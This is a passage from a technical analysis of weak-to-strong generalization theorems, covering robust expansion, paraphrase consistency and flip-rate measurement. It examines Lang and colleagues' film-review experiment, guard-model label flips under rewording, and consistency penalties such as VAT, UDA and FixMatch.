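By the lemma, $\tilde{\mathcal N}(U)$ is one of the sets $V$ over which the minimum is taken, so it can't be smaller than the minimum. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization Through the Data-Centric Lens* (2024) uses the same definitions and also concludes that large robust expansion and an $\eta$-consistent student together ensure that good links reach a large neighbourhood. For correction, $U$ is the set of inputs in $S^{good}$ that the student labels correctly and at which it is $\eta$-consistent, and $A$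 is $S^{bad}$. Good links still carry the correct label across, and the rest of the proof is unchanged.

### What robust expansion costs

In Lang and colleagues' May 2024 definition, the set $V$ can be any set of inputs, not only a subset of $S^{bad}$. The total weight $w(\mathcal N(U), U)$ also covers all neighbours of $U$, most of which may have correct pseudolabels or no pseudolabels. This has a drawback that the paper doesn't discuss.

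Suppose $U$ contains 100 correctly labelled reviews, each with 50 equally common neighbours, and 400 of the resulting 5,000 links lead to mislabelled reviews. With $\eta = 0.1$, up to 500 links may be bad. These could include all 400 links that could correct a mistake, so the lemma guarantees no corrections.

The same happens whenever at most a share $\eta$ of the weight reaches $S^{bad}$. We can then discard every mislabelled neighbour, which makes the robust neighbourhood size in $S^{bad}$ zero. The robust expansion of $U$ is therefore also zero, however good its ordinary expansion is.

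The definition is only part of the cause. As in the earlier example with groups of a hundred inputs, a student that copies the teacher can satisfy a looser consistency requirement. If mislabelled neighbours carry at most a share $\eta$ of the weight at every input in $S^{good}$, the copying student is $\eta$-consistent on all of $S^{good}$, so $\eta$-consistency there cannot by itself guarantee corrections.

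What this does to the tolerance is easiest to calculate for the fully mixed case, where all labelled inputs of a class are neighbours of one another. Ordinary expansion is then perfect, with $c = 1$. Mislabelled inputs carry a share $\alpha$ of every input's neighbour weight, and discarding a share $\eta$ of the weight removes a share $\eta/\alpha$ of them. Hence

$$c = 1 - \frac{\eta}{\alpha}.$$

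With a teacher error of 10 per cent, allowing 5 per cent of neighbours to dissent halves the expansion factor.

Now let teacher error and disagreement both be 0.1. Substituting this $c$ into the tolerance formula, and $\gamma/\eta$ for $\rho$, gives the condition

$$\gamma < \eta\left(0.85 - \frac{0.45}{1 - 10\eta}\right).$$

A small $\eta$ makes the factor in front small, but a large $\eta$ makes the expansion too weak. The best compromise is $\eta \approx 0.027$, where $c$ is about 0.73 and the condition is $\gamma < 0.0063$. The theorem therefore guarantees correction only if the average flip rate is below about 0.6 per cent.

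We can compare this threshold with the true one, because the flip rate in a fully mixed class depends only on the student's accuracy. With two labels and a true error of $\epsilon$, a random input and a random neighbour get different labels with probability $2\epsilon(1 - \epsilon)$. Correction means $\epsilon < 0.1$, which corresponds to a flip rate below 18 per cent. (An error above 90 per cent would also give such a low rate, but the trivial bound limits the student's error to 20 per cent here.) The theorem therefore stops guaranteeing correction at a flip rate about 1/29 of the rate at which correction actually stops.

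Most of this shortfall comes from Markov's inequality, not from robust expansion. The inequality covers the worst case, in which as many inputs as the average permits have flip rates just above $\eta$. Flips in the fully mixed class are not distributed that way. A student with a true error of 4.4 per cent has a flip rate of 4.4 per cent at each input it gets right and 95.6 per cent at each input it gets wrong. At $\eta = 0.044$, its inconsistent share is therefore 4.4 per cent, and with this value for $\rho$ the theorem narrowly guarantees correction. The student's average flip rate is 8.4 per cent, which is 13 times the limit obtained by applying the theorem through Markov's inequality.

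Anyone applying the average-case theorem should therefore measure the inconsistent share directly by testing many neighbours of each input. Testing one random neighbour per input and averaging the results takes less computation but loses nearly all the tolerance. The number of neighbours must be fairly large, because even with 20, a single flip amounts to 5 per cent.

### Which neighbours to count

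The fully mixed class also shows how much depends on the choice of neighbourhood. Let $\beta$ be the share of neighbour weight that leads from correctly labelled inputs to mislabelled ones. If the links are otherwise evenly mixed, the expansion factor is $1 - \eta/\beta$, and with teacher error and disagreement at 10 per cent, the highest average flip rate that the theorem allows is about $0.063\beta$. These are three possible neighbourhoods, all within one true class:

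| Neighbours of a labelled input | $\beta$ | Highest average flip rate |
|---|---|---|
| Labelled inputs with the opposite pseudolabel | 100% | 6.3% |
| All labelled inputs | 10% | 0.63% |
| All inputs, of which 8% are labelled | 0.8% | 0.05% |

The bottom row is probably closest to the film-review experiment, where the rule labels about 8 per cent of the negative reviews. Paraphrases don't link all reviews evenly, so the actual $\beta$ could be higher or lower. But a paraphrase of a review that contains "horrible" will usually keep or drop the word and seldom replace it with "incredible", so very little of the weight would lead to mislabelled reviews. A flip rate of one in 2,000 could then be enough to make the guarantee empty.

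The neighbourhood in the top row is useful because we can find links between correct and wrong pseudolabels without knowing which is which. If there are only two labels and two reviews of the same true class have opposite pseudolabels, exactly one of the pseudolabels is wrong. The difficulty is making sure that both reviews belong to the same class. The "incredible burden" review and its "horrible burden" paraphrase are one such pair, although Lang and colleagues used these pairs to measure expansion, not to test the student's consistency.

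These links are probably harder for a student, because they change the word that determined the pseudolabel. A student that copies the teacher fails on all of them. In the fully mixed class, its average flip rate would be 100 per cent over opposite-pseudolabel neighbours but only 18 per cent over all labelled inputs. The higher tolerance in the top row therefore applies to a harder test, which is also much better at detecting a copy.

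### Inputs without a pseudolabel

Lang and colleagues prove a separate bound for the inputs that the teacher left unlabelled. It is less forgiving of inconsistency. Let $T$ be the unlabelled inputs of one true class and $\rho_T$ the share of them at which the student is inconsistent. The bound is

$$\mathrm{err}(f, y \mid T) \leq \left(1 + \frac{\alpha}{1 - 2\alpha}\right)\rho_T + \max\left\{q,\ \frac{D - c\alpha}{c(1 - 2\alpha)}\right\}.$$

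The coefficient of $\rho_T$ is always above 1. With a teacher error of 10 per cent, it is 1.125, compared with about 0.2 for labelled inputs in the running example.

The proof shows where both parts of the coefficient come from. Let $m$ be the share of $T$ that the student gets wrong while being consistent there. The correctly pseudolabelled neighbours of these inputs get the same wrong label, so the student disagrees with the teacher on them. The inputs in $T$ that it gets right consistently make up a share $1 - \rho_T - m$. Their mislabelled neighbours get the correct label, which is also a disagreement. If both kinds of set expand by a factor of $c$, then

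$$D \geq c(1 - \alpha)\,m + c\,\alpha\,(1 - \rho_T - m).$$

Solving for $m$ gives

$$m \leq \frac{D - c\alpha}{c(1 - 2\alpha)} + \frac{\alpha}{1 - 2\alpha}\,\rho_T.$$

The student may also be wrong at every inconsistent input, which adds another $\rho_T$ and takes the coefficient above 1. On labelled inputs, the fit to the pseudolabels limits such errors, because a mistake on a correctly labelled input is a disagreement with its pseudolabel. An unlabelled input has no pseudolabel, so if the student is inconsistent there, the theorem gives no information about its label.

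With $\alpha = D = 0.1$, $c = 0.8$ and a negligible $q$, the error bound is $0.031 + 1.125\rho_T$. The teacher doesn't label these inputs, so Lang and colleagues compare the student with random guessing, which has an error of 0.5 when there are two labels. The bound stays below 0.5 up to $\rho_T \approx 0.42$. It guarantees that the student is as accurate here as the teacher is on labelled inputs only up to $\rho_T \approx 0.06$.

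This bound also has a side condition, $D + \rho_T < c(1 - q - \alpha)$. It makes no difference in this example, but it matters for the unlabelled negative film reviews, which expand by a factor of 0.98 towards mislabelled reviews and only 0.16 towards correctly labelled ones. A version of the theorem with two separate factors gives a bound of about $0.37 + 4.1\rho_T$, and its side condition fails once $\rho_T$ exceeds about 2 per cent. (The 4.1 comes from the line of the proof before the final simplification, because the simplified coefficient printed in the theorem is negative for these values.) For the positive reviews, with factors of 0.75 and 0.55, the coefficient is about 1.6, and the bound stays below 50 per cent until $\rho_T$ reaches about 11 per cent.

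The average-case version replaces $\rho_T$ with $\gamma/\eta$, where $\gamma$ is now the flip rate for unlabelled inputs, and requires robust expansion towards both parts of $S$. Mislabelled inputs are the bottleneck again, because so few links lead to them. A simpler theorem in the same paper avoids them. It needs expansion only from $T$ to $S^{good}$, and its bound is

$$\mathrm{err}(f, y \mid T) \leq \rho_T + \max\left\{q,\ \frac{D}{c(1 - \alpha)}\right\}.$$

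The simpler theorem normally gives the weaker guarantee. With the measured factors for the film reviews, its error bound is above 50 per cent in both classes even for a fully consistent student. But it can tolerate more flips when labels are scarce. In a fully mixed class where 8 per cent of the inputs are labelled and $\alpha = D = 0.1$, it guarantees better accuracy than guessing up to an average flip rate of about 1 per cent, compared with about 0.3 per cent for the other theorem.

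## Do fine-tuned networks meet the requirement?

Fine-tuned text classifiers often change their labels when someone rewords the text, so few are likely to be consistent at every input. The correction theorems tolerate some inconsistency, but it is hard to say whether students trained on a teacher's labels stay within the limits, because Lang and colleagues assumed consistency in their film-review experiment and most published measurements of how often labels change are for models trained in other ways.

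### Estimating the average flip rate

Measuring the average flip rate $\gamma$ takes no true labels, only a way to sample neighbours. Draw an input at random, draw one of its neighbours, run the student on both and record whether the labels differ. If $\hat\gamma$ is the share of $n$ independent pairs with different labels, Hoeffding's inequality gives

$$P(|\hat\gamma - \gamma| \geq t) \leq 2e^{-2nt^2}.$$

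With 10,000 pairs, the right-hand side is 5 per cent at $t \approx 0.014$, so the estimate is within about 1.4 percentage points of the true rate with 95 per cent confidence. This holds for any student and any data.

This is precise enough to detect a flip rate of 10 per cent, but some of the tolerances calculated in the previous section are below 1 per cent. Hoeffding's inequality is too loose for rates that low. An exact calculation gives a much narrower range. For example, 30 flips in 10,000 pairs imply a rate between about 0.2 and 0.43 per cent.

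The pairs have to be independent. Twenty paraphrases of each of 500 reviews also make 10,000 pairs, but if the paraphrases of a review tend to flip together, the effective sample size is closer to 500, and the margin grows to about 6 points.

The theorems also apply to each true class separately, but measuring the flip rate within each class requires true labels. In the film-review experiment, about a third of the reviews labelled by the rule are truly positive. An overall flip rate of 1 per cent among the labelled reviews could therefore mean 3 per cent among the positive ones and zero among the negative ones.

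Sampling neighbours with the right probabilities is a harder problem. In the definition of $\gamma$, a neighbour's chance of selection is proportional to how often it occurs in the data. A paraphrase generator has its own distribution, and may produce bland rewordings far more often than real reviewers would. Lang and colleagues don't need an assumption about this distribution to measure expansion, and make none, because they only need to know whether a mislabelled review has at least one suitable neighbour. But a flip rate is an average, so it depends on how the neighbours are weighted. One could correct for this by weighting each paraphrase by its natural probability divided by the generator's, but nobody knows the natural probability of a particular film review.

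Labels can also change for reasons unrelated to wording. In *Same Text, Different Prediction* (2026), one change to the technical conditions under which text classifiers ran altered about 1 per cent of the labels for identical texts. Changing the batch size, the number of texts processed together, from 32 to 8 altered none of roughly 800,000 labels. An effect of 1 per cent could hide a flip rate of 0.6 per cent, so the student should label the original and the paraphrase under the same conditions.

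### Searching for a single flip

Worst-case consistency is hard to confirm, although a single flip refutes it. Finding no flips among 100 sampled neighbours shows only that flips are fairly rare in that neighbourhood. Confirming that there are none requires a certificate of the kind described earlier, or a neighbourhood small enough to check in full.

Studies of rewording use several measures, and similar names can refer to quite different things. *Mechanistically Guided LoRA Improves Paraphrase Consistency in Medical Vision-Language Models* (2026) distinguishes a pair-level flip rate, the share of pairs whose answers differ, from a question-level flip rate, the share of questions for which at least one paraphrase changes the answer. *Same Question, Different Answers* (2026) adds a mismatch rate, which compares the answer to the original wording with the majority answer across the paraphrases.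 Suppose that one of an input's four paraphrases flips:

| Measure | Contribution of this input | What it estimates |
|---|---|---|
| Pair-level flip rate | 25% | Average flip rate |
| Question-level flip rate | 100% | Lower limit on the worst-case inconsistent share |
| Mismatch rate | 0% | Neither |

(The "prediction flip rate" in *Same Question, Different Answers* is different again. It is the probability that a correct answer becomes incorrect, or the reverse, so it requires true labels.)

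The question-level rate also depends on how many paraphrases the researchers try. If a student has a flip rate of 2 per cent at every input, five paraphrases will reveal a flip at about 10 per cent of inputs, 20 at about 33 per cent and 100 at about 87 per cent. Two studies of the same model could therefore report very different figures and both be correct.

None of these measures gives the inconsistent share that the average-case theorem needs. Measuring that share requires testing many neighbours of each input. In the earlier example where all labelled reviews of a class are neighbours, the best compromise was $\eta \approx 0.027$. To conclude with 95 per cent confidence that a particular review meets that standard, a researcher would have to test about 110 random neighbours and find no flips.

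### The film-review experiment

The IMDb collection has 25,000 training reviews and 25,000 test reviews. Lang and colleagues trained five linear classifiers on SentenceBERT embeddings, each on a different random 80 per cent of the training reviews that the rule had labelled, and used the other 20 per cent to decide when to stop training. They used the rule's labels for this decision too, whereas much other work uses true labels, which improves accuracy a lot. They did not tune the training settings.

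The expansion estimate used a correctly labelled neighbour for each mislabelled review. These neighbours came from the method that turned "an incredible burden" into "a horrible burden". In the last step, GPT-4 paraphrased one randomly chosen sentence, and a classifier filtered out paraphrases that changed the sentiment.

To estimate expansion, Lang and colleagues divided the share of mislabelled reviews whose rewrite the student labels correctly by the share of correctly pseudolabelled reviews that the student labels correctly. They calculated this ratio for each of the five students and took the smallest. The result could be too low, because a mislabelled review may have suitable neighbours besides the one that GPT-4 wrote. It could also be too high, because the theorem requires the minimum over every student that training might produce and they tried only five. They call this search a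 heuristic, since finding the true minimum is computationally intractable.

These are the results for the reviews that the rule labelled:

| | Negative reviews | Positive reviews |
|---|---|---|
| Share of all reviews | 4% | 2% |
| Teacher error | 11% | 33% |
| Expansion factor | 0.848 | 0.497 |
| Student's disagreement with the teacher, worst run | 12% | 29% |
| Published bound on student error | 5% | 37% |
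| Student error, worst run | 4% | 35% |
| Student error, average run | 4.5% | 30.9% |

(The worst run for negative reviews should not be better than the average run. The two figures come from different tables in the paper, which doesn't explain the discrepancy.)

In each class, the bound and the worst student's error are either both above or both below the teacher's error. The average student was 2 points more accurate than the teacher on positive reviews, but the standard deviation across runs was 4.6 points, so this is weak evidence of correction. On all test reviews, including those without a pseudolabel, the students were 81.8 per cent accurate on average, compared with 89.4 per cent for the same kind of classifier trained on true labels.

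### Measured or assumed?

The published bounds do not include inconsistency. Setting $\rho = 0$ in the tighter theorem reproduces them, giving 0.0497 for negative reviews and 0.374 for positive ones. In the appendix on the experiment, Lang and colleagues write that they "ignore" the inconsistency term because their aim was to find evidence of expansion. Their published bounds for unlabelled reviews, 37 and 33 per cent, also leave out inconsistency.

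So the experiment tests the expansion half of the theory but assumes the consistency half. Both student errors were below their bounds, but this doesn't show that the students were consistent, because adding a positive $\rho$ would only raise the bounds.

The missing term also affects the expansion estimate. The theorem requires expansion of the sets of reviews that a student labels correctly *and* consistently. Identifying those sets requires a consistency test at every review, and the experimental details describe no such test. Expansion was probably measured on all the reviews that the student labels correctly, so the sets used to compute the factors of 0.848 and 0.497 may include reviews that it doesn't label consistently.

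Their data would have allowed a direct check. Each mislabelled review had a rewrite with the same sentiment, and running the student on both would have given a flip rate for these pairs. The published figures narrow it down only roughly. A disagreement of 12 per cent and an error of 4 per cent imply that the student corrected about 86 per cent of the mislabelled negative reviews. If the expansion estimate does cover all the reviews that the student labels correctly, it also implies that the student was right about roughly 82 per cent of the rewrites. Depending on how these successes overlap, the student gave different labels to between 4 and 31 per cent of the pairs. (This combines the worst values from what may be different runs, so it is only approximate.)

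The bag-of-words student, by contrast, reproduced the rule's labels and so would flip on every pair. This suggests that the embedding-based student was considerably more consistent on negative reviews, in a test that deliberately changes the word the teacher depends on. The same calculation for positive reviews gives a range of 3 to 79 per cent, which is too wide to be informative.

Even a low flip rate on these pairs might overstate the student's consistency. The classifier that screened the rewrites appears to have been a linear classifier on the same SentenceBERT embeddings, but trained on true labels. It would tend to reject rewrites whose embeddings had crossed its own decision boundary, and those are the most likely to have crossed the student's boundary too.

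Lang and colleagues define a review's neighbours as the texts that a paraphrase model can generate from it. Taken literally, this definition could include almost any text, because a language model gives every possible text at least a tiny probability unless the sampling method excludes unlikely ones. Only a constant classifier would then be consistent in the worst case. An average-case measure with sensible weights avoids this problem because absurd paraphrases would hardly count.

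Finally, these students were linear classifiers on a frozen network. SentenceBERT already gives paraphrases similar embeddings, and training on the rule's labels could not change those embeddings. Full fine-tuning does change them, and could move "an incredible burden" and "a horrible burden" apart if that helps the network fit the pseudolabels. Results for a linear classifier therefore don't show whether a fully fine-tuned student would be consistent.

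### Flips under paraphrase

Guard models are language models fine-tuned to judge whether another model's reply is safe. *Guarding the Meaning* (Pinneri and Louizos, 2025) tested six of them on replies to ToxiGen, a set of prompts about demographic groups. A small language model, Qwen 1.5 4B, wrote paraphrases of each reply and then removed those it judged to have a different meaning. A guard model gives each reply a safety score between 0 and 1, and a flip occurs when a paraphrase's score falls on the other side of 0.5 from the original's.

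The table shows the percentage of replies for which at least one paraphrase flipped the label, grouped by the score of the original. The last column is for paraphrases in Shakespearean, legal, melodramatic or pirate style.

| Guard model | Score up to 0.25 | Between 0.25 and 0.75 | 0.75 or more | 0.75 or more, unusual style |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA Guard 8B | 50.0 | 83.3 | 0.25 | 6.5 |
| LLaMA Guard 1B | 75.0 | 76.9 | 0.80 | 13.3 |
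| Granite Guardian 8B | 60.0 | 23.6 | 0.06 | 18.9 |
| Granite Guardian 2B | 35.7 | 48.6 | 0.77 | 49.4 |
| ShieldGemma 9B | 38.9 | 50.0 | 0.58 | 9.7 |
| ShieldGemma 2B | 53.1 | 51.4 | 0.49 | 11.5 |

None of the six models is consistent in the worst case. Under ordinary paraphrasing, however, flips were very rare for replies that the model considered clearly safe, while at least a third of the replies it considered clearly unsafe had a flip. If these groups correspond even roughly to the true classes, the models could meet a correction theorem's consistency requirement for safe replies but not for unsafe ones. A single flip rate for the whole data set is therefore of limited use.

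Pinneri and Louizos also give an average flip rate for each model, such as 44.5 per cent for the larger LLaMA Guard. This average weights the three groups equally, whatever their sizes. If 95 per cent of replies were clearly safe, 4 per cent ambiguous and 1 per cent clearly unsafe, only about 4 per cent of all replies would have a flip. Several of the percentages equal simple fractions, such as 5/6 and 10/13, which suggests that some groups contain few replies.

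The grouping also allows a group's flip rate to change when no label does. Temperature scaling, a standard way to make a model less overconfident, moves every score towards 0.5 but never across it, so it can't change any label. Yet Pinneri and Louizos found that it reduced the flip rate of ShieldGemma models in the ambiguous group from 50 per cent to 3 per cent. The drop can only have come from a change in which replies belong to the group.

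The choice of neighbourhood affects consistency at least as much as the choice of model. Granite Guardian 2B's label flipped on 0.77 per cent of clearly safe replies when the paraphrases were ordinary, and on 49.4 per cent when they were in unusual styles. If pirate-style replies almost never occur in the data, they carry almost no weight in the average-case theorem, but they still make an input inconsistent in the worst case.

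Refusals written and checked by hand show the same contrast. The larger LLaMA Guard scores each reply together with its prompt. It gave a formal refusal an average safety score of 0.999, and replacing that refusal with "Hmm, let's talk about something else!" lowered the average only to 0.976. But for at least one prompt the two scores differed by 0.99, so the label flipped.

Some of the flips may be correct. On a standard test of sentence similarity, only 64 per cent of the pairs that the Qwen filter accepted as equivalent were rated very similar by humans. The figure for actual paraphrases should be higher, because that test contains many unrelated pairs. One sentence saying that people must return to their national jurisdictions was paraphrased as "They should go back to their own country." The guard model's score fell from 0.50 to 0.02, and it isn't obvious that it should have stayed the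 same. In the theory, such pairs are part of the separation problem, where the true label itself changes within the allowed alterations.

*Predictive Entropy as a Joint Screen for Error and Paraphrase Instability* (2026) studies a model that answers questions about chest X-rays from the PadChest collection. Before fine-tuning, the model was 78.7 per cent accurate but changed its answer under paraphrase on 74 per cent of items. After targeted fine-tuning, it did so on 13 per cent (114 of 861). Changes of meaning explained few of these 114 flips, as only ten involved a paraphrase that altered the clinical question or reversed its polarity.

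The 74 per cent figure is probably a question-level rate. If the answers are yes or no, and the model is right 78.7 per cent of the time on both the original and a paraphrase, the two answers can differ on at most 42.6 per cent of questions. A pair-level rate of 74 per cent would require the model's accuracy on paraphrases to be below one half.

Under the worst-case theorem, the student could be inconsistent on up to about 26 per cent of the negative film reviews. As a rough comparison, the medical model would have been far over that limit before fine-tuning and might have been within it afterwards. But the 13 per cent figure after fine-tuning is only a lower bound on the model's inconsistency, and the limit depends on an expansion factor that nobody has measured for X-ray questions.

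Flips also seem to be concentrated in a minority of inputs, which helps the networks meet the requirement. In the guard models, flips were much more common for ambiguous replies than for clearly safe ones. In the X-ray study, the model's uncertainty about a single wording predicted flips fairly well. It was higher for a randomly chosen item that flipped than for a randomly chosen stable one about 82 per cent of the time.

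Concentrated flips are far from the worst case that Markov's inequality allows. Suppose 4 per cent of inputs flip half the time and the rest never flip, so the average flip rate is 2 per cent. At $\eta = 0.1$, Markov's inequality bounds the inconsistent share at 20 per cent, but the actual share is 4 per cent.

### Reworded prompts and deliberate attacks

Language models that classify text from a written instruction can also change their answer when the instruction is reworded or rearranged. *Architectural Vulnerability and Reliability Challenges in AI Text Annotation* (2025) tested three Llama models as annotators by reordering the answer options, rotating their positions and reversing the question, all techniques from survey research. The 8-billion-parameter model changed its top label in 10.5 to 25.4 per cent of cases, depending on the technique, and the 405-billion-parameter model did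 so in more than 5 per cent on average. Labels changed less often in the category "New Finding", which is another reason to look at classes separately.

These figures come from comparing each original prompt with one altered version, so they are closer to an average flip rate than to a worst-case measure. Even the largest model's rate looks high next to the average-case tolerances in the previous section, most of which were below 1 per cent. However, these tests change only the instructions around the text. A student with a fixed output for each class, like the film-review classifiers, has no answer options to reorder. The results are more relevant to prompted language models, which often act as the teacher in this setting.

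In older work cited by Pinneri and Louizos, Jin and colleagues (2020) searched for flips more aggressively and showed that small edits can flip a text classifier's prediction while preserving the text's meaning. As with attacks on images, the attack's success rate is only a lower limit on the worst-case inconsistent share. It is also a poor guide to the average flip rate, because a classifier could be vulnerable to one unusual synonym at every input and still be stable under nearly all natural rewordings.

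Contrast sets are a related kind of test, but they detect excessive invariance. A text is edited just enough to change its true label, for example by adding "not", and the classifier passes if its prediction changes too. A constant classifier fails every such test even though it is perfectly consistent. A good score on contrast sets is therefore no evidence that a student is consistent across texts with the same true label.

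### Students trained on a teacher's labels

None of the flip rates above was measured on a student trained to correct a weaker teacher. Models trained on mostly correct labels could well be more consistent than models trained on pseudolabels, because a network that learns its teacher's mistakes has to label some inputs differently from their neighbours. Pretraining might limit this effect, but finding out by how much would require measuring the student's own flip rate.

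*Weak-to-Strong Generalization Through the Data-Centric Lens* reports larger experiments with such students. Its theory attributes correction to overlapping inputs, which contain both an easy pattern that the teacher can use and a hard pattern that only the student can learn. The student learns the hard pattern from these inputs and applies it where the easy pattern is missing. The bound requires an $\eta$-consistent student, and each percentage point of inconsistency on correctly labelled overlapping inputs lowers the guaranteed improvement by $2c\varepsilon_2$ points, where $\varepsilon_2$ is the teacher's error on inputs without the easy pattern. If $c = 0.8$ and $\varepsilon_2 = 0.4$, the guarantee falls by 0.64 points for each point of inconsistency.

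The main experiments use 19 language data sets, with Qwen1.5 0.5B as the teacher and Llama3 8B as the student, and nine data sets where simple rules act as the teacher. They vary the share of overlapping inputs and compare accuracies, but do not measure the student's consistency. The Llama students are again linear classifiers on frozen features. The justification is that Burns and colleagues often found similar results with linear classifiers and with full fine-tuning. But those results were similar in accuracy, and two students with the same accuracy can have very different flip rates.

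In *Generalizing Trust*, Pawelczyk, Sun and colleagues (2025) ran the closest test of robustness in fully trained students. They fine-tuned small Pythia models on true labels, used them to label new data, and fine-tuned larger Pythia models on those labels. They then tested the students on AdvGLUE++, a collection of language tasks with adversarially altered inputs, and on text rewritten in a different style. They concluded that robustness carried over only to a limited extent when both teacher and student were fine-tuned in the ordinary way.

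This suggests that a student doesn't become robust just by learning from a weaker model, but it doesn't supply the number that the theorems need. Pawelczyk and colleagues define robustness as maintaining performance under attack or a change of distribution. Like the image leaderboards, this definition doesn't count flips among predictions that were already wrong. They also didn't choose their altered texts to link the teacher's mistakes to its correct labels. To check whether a student meets the requirement, a researcher would have to measure its inconsistent share in each true class, using the same neighbours as for the expansion factor.

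## Does training for consistency improve correction in practice?

A consistency penalty can lower a student's flip rate without making it more accurate. A constant classifier, for example, has a flip rate of zero. The penalty can also make the student more accurate without correcting the teacher. If the teacher is wrong on 20 per cent of inputs, a penalty that lowers the student's error from 25 to 22 per cent still leaves the student less accurate than its labels. If the student's error is 12 per cent with or without the penalty, the student has corrected the teacher, but not because of the penalty.

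The experiments below mostly report accuracy rather than flip rates, so they can show whether a penalty helps, but not whether it helps by making the student more consistent.

### The worst neighbour or a random one

Virtual adversarial training (VAT), the penalty that Wei and colleagues used, looks for the worst alteration of each input. Miyato, Maeda and colleagues (2017), in *Virtual Adversarial Training*, define the penalty at an input $x$ as

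$$\max_{\|\delta\| \leq r} D\big(p(x),\, p(x + \delta)\big),$$

where $p(x)$ is the student's list of probabilities for the possible labels and $D$ measures how far apart two such lists are. Training adds the average of this penalty over all inputs to the ordinary loss. VAT is therefore a worst-case penalty within each neighbourhood and an average across inputs.

The gradient of $D$ at $\delta = 0$ can't be used to find the worst $\delta$, because the two lists are identical there, so $D$ is at its minimum and its gradient is zero. For small alterations, $D$ is approximately $\tfrac12 \delta^\top H \delta$, where $H$ is the matrix of second derivatives. The survey *Small Data Challenges in Big Data Era* (2019) explains that the worst direction is therefore the dominant eigenvector of $H$, the direction in which $D$ curves most steeply. Power iteration finds it by starting from a random direction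 and repeatedly multiplying by $H$. Each multiplication takes about as much computation as one gradient, and in practice one multiplication is often considered enough. Miyato and colleagues put the total computation at no more than three times that of ordinary training.

Random noise would take less computation, but it tests very little. In 10,000 dimensions, a random perturbation typically has only about 1 per cent of its length along any particular direction, including the worst one. Miyato and colleagues cite earlier findings that networks trained with random noise often remain vulnerable to a small, well-chosen alteration.

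Even with the right direction, the penalty is only loosely related to whether labels flip. Suppose there are two labels and $D$ is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard choice. An alteration that lowers a label's probability from 0.51 to 0.49 flips the label, but the penalty is only about 0.0008. An alteration that lowers it from 0.99 to 0.60 doesn't flip the label, but the penalty is more than 500 times as large.

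Unsupervised data augmentation (UDA) samples its neighbours at random instead. In *Unsupervised Data Augmentation for Consistency Training*, Xie, Dai and colleagues (2019) alter photographs with random combinations of standard image operations. They paraphrase texts by translating them from English into French and back, with some randomness so that the paraphrases vary. The penalty is the cross-entropy between the student's predictions for the original and the altered copy, so on average it reflects the typical neighbour rather than the worst one.

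UDA also uses a confidence threshold in its image experiments. On CIFAR-10, for example, the penalty skips any photograph where the student's highest probability is 0.8 or less. This avoids spreading guesses, but it also excludes the predictions most likely to flip.

Whether such a penalty can help with correction depends on which alterations are used. Back-translation might turn "an incredible burden" into "an unbelievable burden", which links the mislabelled review to complaints that the film-review rule doesn't label. For topic classification, Xie and colleagues instead replace uninformative words and keep the distinctive ones. With the film-review rule as teacher, this method would probably leave "incredible" and "horrible" in place, so each altered review would have the same pseudolabel as its original. A student that copied the rule would then be perfectly consistent, so the penalty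 would not discourage copying.

FixMatch, which Sohn and colleagues introduced in 2020, is a similar method to UDA, applied to images. The student first labels a lightly altered copy of a photograph, such as a flipped or shifted one. If the student is confident enough, this label becomes the training target for a heavily altered copy of the photograph. FixMatch also samples its alterations at random, so it penalises the student's average inconsistency, rather than its worst case, over the inputs where the student is confident.

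These methods come from semi-supervised learning, in which a few inputs have true labels and the rest have none. UDA had an error rate of 4.2 per cent on IMDb with 20 labelled reviews, but this says nothing about correction, since no teacher had mislabelled anything. The theory that Xie and colleagues offer has the same limit. They treat inputs as a network linked by the augmentations, and assume that one labelled example is enough to label everything connected to it. If the network has $k$ separate groups with shares $P_1, \dots, P_k$, the probability that $m$ labelled examples leave a new input without a label is

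$$\sum_{i=1}^{k} P_i\,(1 - P_i)^m.$$

With 100 equal groups and 500 labelled examples, this is about 0.7 per cent. But if the only label in a group is wrong, the same process spreads the mistake to the whole group.

### Adding the penalty one step at a time

Wei and colleagues tested the effect of VAT on pseudolabels directly, in six image-recognition tasks. In each task, they trained a teacher on true labels from one data set and used it to label images from another. For example, a teacher trained on handwritten digits (MNIST) labelled photographs of house numbers (SVHN). They then trained a new network on these pseudolabels and added the components of their method one at a time. These are the accuracies on the second data set, in per cent:

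| Teacher's data → student's data | Teacher | Pseudolabels only | + VAT | + layer margins | + dropped pseudolabels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST → SVHN | 35.8 | 38.3 | 41.7 | 42.5 | 46.8 |
| MNIST → MNIST-M | 57.3 | 60.7 | 79.8 | 81.4 | 93.8 |
| SVHN → MNIST | 85.4 | 92.3 | 97.6 | 97.9 | 98.9 |
| SynDigits → SVHN | 86.3 | 90.6 | 93.4 | 93.8 | 94.8 |
| SynSigns → GTSRB | 77.8 | 85.7 | 90.5 | 93.0 | 95.4 |
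| STL-10 → CIFAR-10 | 58.7 | 62.0 | 62.3 | 63.9 | 67.0 |

The "layer margins" step also disturbs the network's hidden layers during the search for the worst alteration, so that consistency on the training images is more likely to carry over to new ones. The last step drops the worst-fitting pseudolabels and rewards confident predictions instead.

In all six tasks, the student trained on pseudolabels alone was more accurate than its teacher, by 2.5 to 7.9 points, so some correction took place without a consistency penalty. VAT then added between 0.3 and 19.1 points. The average gain was 6 points, or 3.3 without the second task, which had the largest gain. Layer margins added another 1.2 points on average, and dropping pseudolabels added 4.0.

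The comparison isn't entirely even. Wei and colleagues chose the learning rate separately for each method, but with VAT they also chose the penalty weight from three values, which could raise the accuracies in the later columns. They report the best accuracy reached during training, measured with true labels. Most of the figures come from a single run, although the last column averages three. Under these conditions a gain of 0.3 points means very little, but the conditions can hardly explain a gain of 19 points.

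It's less clear that these gains confirm the theorem, which requires the teacher to be wrong on less than a third of every class. In three of the six tasks, including the one with the largest gain, the teacher's overall error was above 40 per cent, so at least one class must have broken this condition. The theorem therefore can't explain why VAT helped on those tasks.

Wei and colleagues also tried the penalty without pseudolabels. The network learned from the first data set's true labels, and on the second it was trained only to make confident, consistent predictions. In five of the six tasks it was less accurate than the teacher, and on traffic signs (SynSigns → GTSRB) its accuracy fell from 77.8 to 42.8 per cent. On the sixth task, CIFAR-10, it reached 67.6 per cent, slightly above the full method. The theory allows for the poor results because, without pseudolabels, it guarantees at most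 an accurate grouping of the inputs, and only if the network uses every label often enough, which this training did not enforce.

In the BigGAN experiment, accuracy rose from 93.74 to 95.69 per cent after retraining with pseudolabels and VAT, which removed almost a third of the errors. The paper gives no result for retraining without VAT, so the experiment can't separate the effect of VAT from that of retraining on pseudolabels. The six tasks suggest that some of the improvement would have happened without VAT.

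### Text models trained on rules

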